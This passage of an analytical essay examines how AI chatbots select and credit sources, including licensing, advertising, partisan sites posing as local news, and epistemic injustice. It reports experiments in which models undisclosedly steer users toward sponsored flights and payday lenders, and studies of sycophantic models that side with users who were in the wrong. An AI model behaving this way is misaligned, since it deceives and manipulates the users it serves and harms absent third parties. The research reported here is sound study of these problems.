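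For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and collected 2,848 responses. The index of citation concentration was 0.68 overall. It was highest for ChatGPT (0.648), followed by Gemini (0.595), Perplexity (0.563) and Copilot (0.492). The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of sites were cited only once.

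The index leaves out every site that received no citations. If the example above included four more sites with relevant pages and no citations, *G* would rise from 0.45 to 0.725. A low figure therefore does not mean that the chatbot cited every site with relevant pages. The index may also depend on the number of citations, because a chatbot that cites more pages has more chances to repeat a site. ChatGPT cited 14.7 sources per response and Copilot 8.4.

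Of the citations that went to the top 25 sites, a third were to government websites, 15.2% to Wikipedia and 8.8% to social media. News outlets hardly appeared. The thousands of less-cited sites may not be a better source of first-hand accounts. Detection software classified about 16% of the pages it could check as AI-generated, and 97.1% of these came from outside the top 25. The true share is probably higher, because the software had earlier missed nearly a third of the articles in a sample from sites known for machine-written text. Such pages make the range of sites look wider without adding anyone's first-hand account.

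A chatbot's ownership can affect which sources it cites. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 questions to the websites and apps of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen, and analysed 160,860 citations. News media received 28.8% of the citations, social media and independent creators 16.4%, and government institutions 4.5%. In the Doubao app, one domain received 28.6% of citations, a concentration the researchers connect to Douyin, the video platform owned by the same company. On DeepSeek, the top domain received only about 5%. People who post on a platform may therefore be more likely to reach users of a chatbot with the same owner. The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject, since they work for Aidso's research institute and collected the data with Aidso's monitoring tool.

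### Cited but barely used

A link under an answer is weak evidence that the model used the page. DeepSeek and Yuanbao place markers in their answers to show which source supports which passage. Zhen and colleagues found that 39.3% of the sources the two chatbots listed had no marker in the text. The chatbots may have used some of these sources without marking them, so the figure is not an exact measure of unused sources.

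In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied how search-based AI systems select and summarise sources. They gave 11,000 real Google queries to several systems and compared the citations with ordinary search results. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of the ordinary results, but only 8.5% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and 0.1% of those from GPT-4o mini with search.

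For a sample of 1,100 queries per system, the researchers split each answer into single factual statements. Software estimated the probability that some passage of each cited page supported each statement. The average for AI Overviews was 0.447. Pages from social media and forums scored 22.1 percentage points below the average for their answer, while Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above it.

Forums and social media's share of the sources in AI Overviews is about 63% of their share of ordinary results (8.5% against 13.4%), and each of their pages supports about half as much of the answer as an average source (0.226 against 0.447). Multiplying the two ratios gives them roughly a third of the influence that their share of ordinary results would suggest. This figure is approximate, partly because Google produced an overview for only 57.8% of the queries.

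Some of the shortfall may come from the method, which favours long pages because they have more passages that might match a statement. When the researchers averaged over all passages instead of taking the best match, the disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. Forum posts are often short, so this may explain part of their low score. The measure also cannot show whether a page deserved more weight, since a forum post may be irrelevant. Pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below average in AI Overviews, which is a more worrying result for complaints.

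Huang and colleagues also found that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% of AI Overviews. They suggest that search makes answers sound more certain than their sources, but these figures only compare answers with other answers, and there is less reason to hedge after looking something up. Researchers would have to compare an answer with a resident's post to find out whether her "I think it started in April" becomes "it started in April".

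### Who gets the credit

Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. Most readers will therefore not notice an outlet that the answer links to but does not name.

In early 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight chatbots could identify the source of a news story. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, they chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every chatbot an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, although Google returned the original article in its first three results for every excerpt. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of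 the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 responses. Some chatbots credited a copy on Yahoo News or AOL, even when the original publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company.

People seldom ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and companies have since replaced the models in this test. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a more recent study by two McGill University researchers, used ordinary questions about the news. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on Canadian journalism, first without web search and then with it.

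Without search, 74% of the models' responses about events from before their training cutoff showed at least some knowledge of the story, and 92% of those responses named no source. This is unsurprising, because pretraining does not give a model a reliable record of where its information came from.

The researchers asked the chatbots, with search turned on, about the topics of 140 recent articles. The share of answers that contained some of an article's distinctive reporting ranged from 54% for ChatGPT to 81% for Gemini. Of all the answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named any Canadian source in the text. Depending on the chatbot, 1% to 16% named the outlet that published the chosen article. Some of these omissions may be fair, since the chatbot could have read another outlet's version of the same story.

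When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the chatbots named the outlet 74% to 97% of the time. Bridgman and Owen conclude that naming sources is a design choice. However, repeating a name from the question is much easier than working out which newsroom broke a story, so the experiment does not show that chatbots could identify the original newsroom themselves.

Both studies count credit to news outlets, not to the people whose testimony the outlets report. An answer might name the local paper but describe the account of a woman it interviewed only as "reports of discoloured water", so the reader would not know that someone had seen the water herself.

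### Partisan sites that look like local news

Naming a source helps readers only if they can tell who runs it. Less than two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat, and NPR could not find out who ran them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo reports that Google's products did not promote the sites.

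NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had published a broader audit in September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local news, six on each side. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often (70.8% of its answers) and Grok least often (29.2%).

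The analysts chose the prompts with these sites in mind, so the 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the difference between Copilot (54.2%) and Claude (50%) is one answer. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that chatbots choose sources badly. NPR's test of a different network supports the main finding for ChatGPT, though not for the other six chatbots.

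Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more during the period, so the gap may reflect volume more than political preference in the chatbots. If so, a network with enough money to publish constantly could gain a credibility excess over a local paper with two reporters.

### Foreign falsehoods

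Chatbots did better in a 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. The team wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently spread, and put them to popular chatbots and the largest search engines (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on uncritically (Huo, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, 2026). The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

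A search engine may list a false article without comment, while a chatbot can compare it with other pages and tell the reader it is false. So although merging sources can remove a witness's account, it can also let a chatbot correct a lie. Chatbots don't always do this. In one answer NewsGuard describes, Copilot cited a fake news site for the false claim that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition. French investigators had linked the site to employees of Chinese state media.

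The 2026 test's results are more encouraging than those of NewsGuard's audit from the year before. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots had stopped declining to answer and were more likely than before to repeat falsehoods about breaking news. But the 2026 test used different questions from the audit, so the improvement is hard to measure.

The propaganda and partisan-site tests measured different things, so chatbots could do well on the first and poorly on the second. In the propaganda test, a chatbot did well if it rejected a false claim, and it could often find rebuttals that journalists had published. The Beacon's stories about McCann's policies may all be accurate, but its readers did not know that the site existed to promote him. A chatbot that checks only whether claims are true would miss this.

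### Established sources and first-hand accounts

The obvious remedy is to prefer established sources, which protects readers most in a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists online. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propaganda exploits such gaps. The anonymous operators of a new site can abandon it and start another without losing the kind of reputation that an outlet with known owners and a long record has built. Simply ranking forum posts higher would also encourage campaigns to write posts in the name of invented residents.

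Preferring established sources does harm when they have not investigated or all repeat the same official statement. In Flint in early 2015, a search limited to government websites and national newspapers would have returned mostly the state's assurances. A ban on partisan publishers could also have excluded Curt Guyette's story about lead, which came from the ACLU, an advocacy organisation. Unlike the Kalamazoo Beacon, the ACLU published under its own name and gave evidence that others could check.

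Small outlets can also expose sites that imitate local news. Novaknown credits the Juneau Independent, a local publication in Alaska, with identifying the political groups behind two partisan sites there, one of them called The Alaska Independent. A system might have missed this report if it favoured only large news organisations, or cited the imitator if it accepted any site with a local-sounding name.

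Which sources a search system should prefer depends on the question. For the legal limit on lead in drinking water, an official source is best and a forum adds little. If someone asks whether the water changed colour last week, the households are the best witnesses, and the utility may not know yet. A search system could search once with the utility's terms and once with the residents' ("orange tap water", "smells of sewage"). It could then report the official tests and the residents' accounts separately, with dates and the number of households reporting.

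Counting accounts helps only if they are independent, which is hard to establish online. For example, the Kalamazoo Beacon and its nine sister sites belonged to a larger group of 37, which a digital security firm identified.

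## Licensing, advertising and the wish to please users

AI companies need recent reporting from publishers, income from advertisers, and users who don't switch to a rival. Each need gives a company a reason to favour some speakers over others, but researchers know more about these incentives than about their effect, if any, on chatbots' answers.

### Publishers that sell access and publishers that refuse it

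A publisher can license its articles to an AI company, block the company's crawlers, or do neither. OpenAI pays the Guardian to use its journalism in short summaries and extracts, and credits the paper. The BBC blocks AI crawlers by listing them in robots.txt, the standard file for excluding crawlers, though a crawler can ignore it.

OpenAI runs one crawler for training text, another for its search index and a third that fetches pages when a user's question requires them. A newspaper can therefore refuse to supply training data and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. Google gave publishers less choice. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a site could leave the Gemini app freely, but could not leave AI Overviews without becoming less visible in ordinary search. The UK's competition regulator said publishers should be able to leave AI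 Overviews without losing that visibility, and Google replied that it was exploring new controls.

In *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, measured which outlets appear in AI products' news answers. In October and November 2025, it put 100 questions written by a Claude model to four products and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the Daily Mail in 0%. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC, but AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the questions that produced an overview, and Perplexity used it for 36% of questions.

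Perplexity's figure is surprising because the BBC blocks its crawlers too, and had threatened to sue the company in 2025. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, accused Perplexity of getting around such blocks with undeclared crawlers. Perplexity said it respects robots.txt but also works with outside companies' crawlers, and that it had changed its agreements with those companies to make sure they respect the file too.

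### What a licensing deal can explain

These figures can't show that OpenAI favours the Guardian because of the deal. A large, well-known newspaper with a big archive is more likely to get a deal, and a search system is more likely to find and cite it for the same reasons. Outlets with deals would therefore receive more citations even if OpenAI ignored the deals when it chose sources.

IPPR's other results suggest that the BBC's absence may matter more than the Guardian's deal with OpenAI. Gemini used the Guardian in 53% of its answers, which that deal cannot explain. The Guardian was the most-cited news source on ChatGPT and Gemini, which didn't use the BBC, while the BBC came first on AI Overviews and Perplexity. When the country's most popular news outlet is missing, another large outlet is likely to take its place.

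To isolate the effect of a deal, researchers would have to follow a licensed outlet and a similar unlicensed one over time. Suppose the licensed outlet appears in 20% of answers before its deal and 30% after, while the unlicensed one rises from 18% to 26%. The estimated effect is (30 − 20) − (26 − 18) = 2 percentage points, not 10. Even those 2 points might not be favouritism, because a publisher that signs a deal may stop blocking crawlers at the same time, giving the AI company access to more of its articles.

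The payments are documented, but their effect on answers is not, and IPPR says this question still needs answering. It also warns that if licensed outlets appear more prominently, smaller and local publishers will lose out because they are less likely to get deals.

### What happens after a publisher blocks

The effects of blocking are easier to study because old copies of robots.txt show when each site began to block. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) combined these records with estimates of the visits that 8,082 news sites received from chatbots and search engines over the 48 months to December 2025. They took ratings of each site's reliability and politics from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating organisation.

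By the end of the period, 2,613 of the sites had blocked ChatGPT's search or page-fetching crawlers at some point, 2,331 had blocked Perplexity's, and 484 had blocked Claude's. Sites with high ratings for factual reporting made up 85 to 97% of those blocking each chatbot, but 54.5% of the sample. Few of the smallest sites blocked any crawlers. The pool of sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity therefore became less reliable on average and more concentrated in a few outlets.

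The sites the chatbots sent readers to in 2025 had better average ratings for factual reporting than the sites ordinary search sent them to, partly because the chatbots sent more readers to academic journals. But newspapers received only 6 to 13% of the chatbots' referrals, compared with 23.6% of those from search.

Zhou and colleagues compared changes in Perplexity referrals at sites that blocked with changes at sites that hadn't. The two groups' referrals had followed similar trends before the blocking, which makes the comparison more convincing. Blocking lowered the natural logarithm of a site's referrals by 0.61 to 0.65, which means the site lost about 46 to 48% of the visitors Perplexity would have sent it. The percentages are approximate because the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, which matters for sites with few visitors.

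Zhou and colleagues also found that a publisher's referrals rose by about 52% when the share of similar-sized publishers blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points. The increase was largest among the biggest publishers and close to zero, or negative, among the smallest. The researchers conclude that when one large outlet blocks Perplexity, the visitors it would have received mostly go to another large outlet.

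A 52% rise seems too large to come only from displaced visitors. If sites with 10% of a group's traffic lost half of it, and the remaining sites received all of that traffic, their total would grow by less than 6%. Perplexity was also growing during these months. The calculation removes growth that all sites shared but not faster growth among large sites, which probably accounts for some of the 52%. The finding that small publishers gained little is more believable than the exact size of the large publishers' gains.

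Referrals also measure only clicks. A chatbot can rely heavily on an article that nobody opens, so the study can't show whose accounts disappeared from the answers. The people left out probably include some who had no part in the publisher's decision. If a BBC reporter interviews a woman about her orange tap water and no other outlet has the story, ChatGPT may miss her account because the BBC blocks the chatbot.

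### Collective licensing

IPPR recommends collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates with AI companies on behalf of many publishers. A local paper that no AI company would approach could then be paid on the same terms as a national one, and would have less reason to block AI crawlers. This could make chatbots more likely to include accounts like those of Flint's residents, which appeared first in local outlets.

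Much would depend on how the organisation divided the money. Payment per citation would mostly reward outlets that chatbots already cite, while payment per article would reward publishing in bulk, as partisan networks that imitate local news already do. Someone would have to decide who counts as a news publisher, and an advocacy organisation like the ACLU might not qualify. A licence also only lets a chatbot use an article, without requiring the search system to rank it highly or the model to keep what the people quoted in it said.

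In January 2026, the UK regulator said it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair payment by Google. IPPR proposed stronger requirements and a BBC-led news service supported by public money.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults using ChatGPT's free version or its cheapest subscription. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the end of August, the ad business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI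 begins* (2026) reports that Google already showed ads in AI Overviews, but said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for them in the Gemini app.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising system has its own models and code, separate from those that write the reply. Software first turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find possible ads. A language model trained for the purpose then interprets the conversation and selects candidates. Other programs check that each ad is relevant and follows the rules, and an auction determines its position and price. The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's reply with a neutral introduction by another model.

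OpenAI promises in *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), its announcement of ad tests in ChatGPT, that ads do not influence answers and that it always labels them. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and ads are not allowed near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Under that rule, a resident who asks whether orange water is safe to drink shouldn't see an ad, but might see one after asking which filter to buy.

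This separation guards against an advertiser changing the wording of an answer, but it can't rule out less direct influence, because the same company trains the model that writes the answers. If a company judged new models by advertising income, it would have a reason to keep one that more often treated questions about water as questions about filters. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and it says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

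Outsiders could test part of the promise. Users of the free version can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages, so researchers could put the same questions to accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. If the answers differed by more than chance would explain, ads would be influencing them. But the test would miss any influence on training, because both groups of accounts would use the same model.

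Other designs would offer less protection. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes a chatbot that fetches information and ads through separate calls but then blends the ads into its answer. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September 2026. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. That conversation has no independent answer above the ad, and a customer with a complaint about the business would be telling it to the business's own agent.

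### Models that an operator asks to sell

Many companies build shopping and travel assistants on other companies' models and write the instructions themselves. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models behave when such instructions conflict with the user's interests. They told 23 models to act as a flight-booking assistant and encouraged but did not require them to give priority to certain sponsoring airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could offer a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at roughly half the price.

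Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked to book a flight with it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably in about 95% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the sponsors at random.

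An undisclosed sponsor gets a credibility excess, as a party newspaper does when a chatbot repeats its claims without naming it. The experiment did not include passengers' complaints, so it can't show whether sponsorship also makes a model leave out the sponsor's dissatisfied customers. Complaints would be simple to add, and whether a model omits them matters more for testimony than ticket prices do.

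The results show what can happen when an operator has the same model advise customers and sell to them. They are not evidence about ads in ChatGPT, which come from a separate system. Even when the models were given both jobs, revenue as such did not drive their behavior. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, most models responded more consistently to the user's interests than to the size of the commission.

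### What users can do, and what labels add

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then tested whether a short request added to the user's message would counteract the operator's instructions. The table gives the share of trials in which the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the user | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
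|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| First list all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, but the paper's title overstates the table's effect. That request also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and this instruction worked almost as well without a table. The request to disregard sponsors is more relevant to questions with no price to compare, but users have to suspect sponsorship before they would think to make it.

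The exact rates depend on which model judges the replies. In trials without an added request, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time according to GPT-4o and 71% according to GPT-4o mini, which judged the same replies. The effect of the last request hardly varied between judges.

Desperate users are less able to protect themselves. In one test, the operator told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, and a user described being in financial trouble. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that only safety training can prevent this, but an operator could also prevent it by refusing such sponsors.

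The models in these tests often failed to mention sponsorship, so disclosure should not be left to them. A program with a list of sponsored products can label them every time, as OpenAI says it does with its ads. For news, IPPR proposes standard "nutrition labels" that show where an answer comes from and how the system chose its sources. A useful label would show which of the cited outlets the company pays and which major outlets it can't use. For example, it could state that the BBC does not allow the service to use its reporting, which readers couldn't learn from a list of citations.

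A reader who sees the label "licensed partner" can't tell how much less to trust the choice of source, if at all, unless someone has measured whether licensing changes the ranking. The company could help by publishing how often it cites its licensed partners when its ranking software has no information about the deals.

### Agreeing with the person who is asking

A chatbot can also favour someone who pays nothing, because companies want users to be satisfied. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It affects testimony most when the user describes a dispute with someone who isn't there. If a tenant asks about a quarrel with her landlord, she can rate the answer, ask again or cancel her subscription, while the landlord will probably never know about the conversation.

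Suppose that tenants and landlords each prefer the answer that takes their side in 60% of comparisons. Each of them rates answers to their own account of a quarrel, so both groups tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward model can learn to favour agreement itself. If they all rated answers to the same neutral description, their preferences would largely cancel out. With β at 0.1, the optimum under the formula for preference tuning turns an even chance of agreeing into odds of (0.6/0.4)^10 to 1, or about 98%.

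There is some direct evidence that user feedback has this effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The users who tried the model before its release liked it, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI had made other changes at the same time that it thought might have contributed, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

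Myra Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the strongest experiments. In a study published in Science in 2026, they found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When readers had decided that the post's author was in the wrong, the models sided with the author about half the time. The readers had also seen only the author's account, so the models' mistake was failing to use what the author had admitted, not lacking the other side's version.

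The team then had more than 2,400 people read or hold conversations about personal conflicts, some with an agreeable model and others with a less agreeable one. Those who got the agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This is clear evidence of a commercial incentive, because the same behaviour that harms the absent person makes users more willing to return. It doesn't show that companies deliberately train models to behave this way.

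A 2025 paper from the same group tested the problem more directly by giving models the same conflicts twice, with the user speaking for a different party each time. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong. Some of these answers may be defensible, since each account can leave out what counts against the person giving it. But a model that judged only the conduct described should not clear both parties this often when one of them had clearly behaved badly.

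Companies have replaced or will soon replace the models used in these studies, and newer ones may be less agreeable. After the 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test models for sycophancy before releasing them and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay its release. According to MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*, OpenAI's advertising principles also rule out optimising for engagement. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage them to rely on it more than is good for them. Outsiders can't see which measures the companies use to choose between versions of a model.

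They can, however, repeat the test with both sides of a conflict on every new model, and developers could do so before release. Developers could also ask people who have read both accounts to rate the answers, so that the absent party's version counts during training. These ratings cost more than a thumbs-up from the user, and for most quarrels people bring to a chatbot, no second account is available.

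A less agreeable model should not simply doubt its users, because some models already give certain speakers' reports no weight, and training a model to be sceptical of everyone could make this worse. When a tenant says that her landlord hasn't answered her messages for three weeks, the model usually has good reason to believe her. When she adds that he is trying to force her out, she is drawing a conclusion about his motives, and the model can say what else might explain his silence. The same distinction applies if the user is an official in a town like Flint who writes that residents are exaggerating and asks for help with a reassuring reply. He knows what his department's tests found, but whether residents are exaggerating depends on what came out of their taps, which they know first-hand.

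## When unequal treatment of testimony is unjust

A chatbot has reason to believe residents over an official about their tap water, because the residents know it first-hand. But developers could follow a different standard and have the chatbot give each speaker credibility in proportion to her reliability, give each view a share of the answer in proportion to how many people hold it, or include every reasonable view. An answer that is fair by one of these standards can be unjust by another.

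Three cases show the differences. In the first, someone claims that the Earth is flat. In the second, a patient says he is in severe pain, although scans and blood tests show nothing wrong. In the third, survivors describe abuses in detention camps, and the government denies that the abuses happened. Xinjiang, in western China, is a real example of the third case. Kay and colleagues, citing the UN human rights office, refer to extensive evidence and eyewitness accounts of mass detention and forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The Chinese government has described the camps as vocational training centres.

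### Four standards, three cases

Fricker's standard is that speakers should get credibility in proportion to their reliability. A flat-earther deserves almost no credibility about the shape of the Earth, because centuries of measurement contradict him. The patient deserves a lot of credibility about how much he hurts, since nobody else can feel it, but less about the cause. The survivors also deserve a lot of credibility if people from different camps independently describe the same treatment, especially since the government would be admitting to crimes if it agreed with them. A chatbot can't observe reliability, so it depends on signs such as an official web address or fluent prose. A model that had learned to trust government websites in general would treat the government's denial as credible.

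Lackey (2018) argues in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* that matching credibility to the evidence is not enough to prevent injustice. She imagines male scientists who never consider whether their female colleagues are reliable because they don't intend to rely on them. The men have not misjudged anyone, but they have wronged the women and missed crucial data. Yet it would be absurd to require people to assess every speaker. A surgeon in the middle of an operation, for example, doesn't have to judge how much the nurses know about the weather. In a second version of the story, the men correctly judge the women to be reliable but, without any evidence, always consider themselves more reliable and so reject what the women tell them. Lackey calls this hearer-excess testimonial injustice. A doctor would do something similar if she accepted that a patient was honest and sensible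 but trusted an unproven computer score over the patient's account.

Giving each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it avoids having to judge who is right. This suits a question such as what voters think of a new tax, but it works badly in all three cases. If 2% of people believed that the Earth was flat, their view would get ten words of a 500-word answer about its shape, and in a country where most people believed it, it would get most of the answer. Any two doctors would get more space than the patient they disagreed with. The survivors are few, while a state can pay any number of people to repeat its denial. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, borrows the term "epistemic conformism" from the philosopher Martin Miragoli for treating information as relevant just because it is common. A language model trained to match the frequencies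 in its data has some of this tendency from the start.

Whether a chatbot can include every reasonable view depends on what "reasonable" means. If a view is reasonable whenever some people sincerely hold it, the flat-earther's view is included. If it also has to be compatible with strong evidence, his view is excluded, and so is the government's denial. In the patient's case, the chatbot would report his account alongside his doctor's doubts, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone decide whether to treat the pain. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) argues that no AI system can be neutral, so developers should add perspectives and keep them open to challenge instead of trying to remove bias. But she also warns against making a system neutral about human trafficking, so even on her view someone has to exclude some positions.

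Giving priority to first-hand experience is related to standpoint epistemology, the view that a person's social position can affect what evidence she has and whether she recognises it. Such priority works best for testimony about pain. It also supports the camp survivors' testimony about what guards did to them, but someone held in one camp can't tell from that experience how many people the state has detained. The guards were there too, so first-hand experience alone can't settle a dispute between a guard and a prisoner. Even the flat-earther can truthfully report that the horizon looks flat from the beach, and he goes wrong only in what he infers from it. Priority should therefore cover what people were in a position to observe, not everything they conclude. With that limit, it is close to a special case of judging testimony by its reliability, because people are usually most reliable about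 what they have seen and felt.

The four standards disagree most about the survivors. Counting how many people hold each view favours the government, including every view may give both sides a place, and the other two standards favour the survivors. Reliability is the best standard for questions of fact, and first-hand observation is strong evidence of it. An answer should include several views when well-informed people still disagree, and the number of people who hold a view matters when the question is what people think.

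Somebody still has to decide who is reliable and which views are reasonable. At present, developers mostly decide this through the raters, filters and sources they choose, and governments sometimes do so through content rules. A government can't fairly judge the reliability of people who accuse it, but letting the people who feel unheard decide doesn't solve the problem either. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*, points out that before a public debate has run its course, nobody may know whether a group is misunderstood or pleading for special treatment. His example is people who want surgeons to amputate healthy limbs that feel alien to them, and he doesn't claim to know which description fits them. This uncertainty is a good reason for developers to publish how they judge reliability and to revise those judgments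 when the people concerned produce new evidence.

### Prejudice, institutions and fair shares

Fricker holds that testimonial injustice requires prejudice, which she defines as a judgement that resists counter-evidence because the person has an emotional stake in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are worse than men at abstract thought and has never met evidence against it. His belief is false but not irrational. He would be prejudiced if he still held it after studying beside very able women at university.

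If a chatbot has no attitudes, it has no emotional stake in anything and can't be prejudiced in this sense. GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to ignore speakers described as Black would then be a credibility deficit but not a testimonial injustice. Like Solomon before university, the model learned from whatever its developers gave it. The developers may be more like Solomon after university. If they have seen the measurements and release the model unchanged, they are ignoring counter-evidence, although their motive may be cost or haste rather than any feeling about the group.

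De Bruin (2025), in *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*, gives a looser account of the cause. He asks why anyone would discard useful information, like a white swimmer who ignores a Black lifeguard's warning about sharks and dies. Drawing on economics and psychology, he answers that some hearers disbelieve a speaker because doing so suits their view of the world, which he calls motivated cognition. Others use mental shortcuts that save effort but cause systematic errors. He considers motivated cognition the most typical source of testimonial injustice but counts the shortcuts as a source too. A model that has learned to treat dialect as a sign of carelessness looks more like the second kind of hearer, since the mistake brings it no benefit.

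Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, moves the question from individuals to systems. According to Christman, she identifies three ways in which groups can lose credibility even if no individual does anything wrong:

- People have unequal access to the markers of credibility, such as education.
- People favour their own group (ethnocentrism).
- People who spend time together come to see the world alike (shared reality bias).

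None of these requires a machine to have attitudes, and each has a counterpart in chatbot development. Quality filters favor polished writing, which reflects schooling. Raters may prefer answers that sound familiar, and the people who publish most online mainly read one another. Fricker has since taken up the idea, and her talk abstract in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* credits Anderson with extending testimonial injustice from individual exchanges to structures.

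Anderson's remedy is integration, which brings different people and institutions into the same inquiry. A developer could apply this by having residents of a poor city help decide which deleted web pages a filter should have kept. Anderson's account also helps explain why the flat-earther has no complaint. In the passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *structural testimonial injustice*, she says that speakers suffer an injustice when unequal access to education limits their chances of taking part as knowers. Someone who had a good education and rejects astronomy has not suffered that injustice. Christman adds that structural remedies need support from the people who live under them, and gives US affirmative action as an example of a policy that resentment has weakened.

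In *Two concepts of epistemic injustice* (2010), the philosopher David Coady argues that people can suffer an injustice by getting less than a fair share of knowledge, as well as by getting too little credibility. This account is the easiest to apply to a system without attitudes. If a chatbot gives Somali speakers worse medical information than English speakers, the Somali speakers get less knowledge, whatever anyone intended. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* makes the related point that focusing on prejudice leaves questions about fair distribution unanswered.

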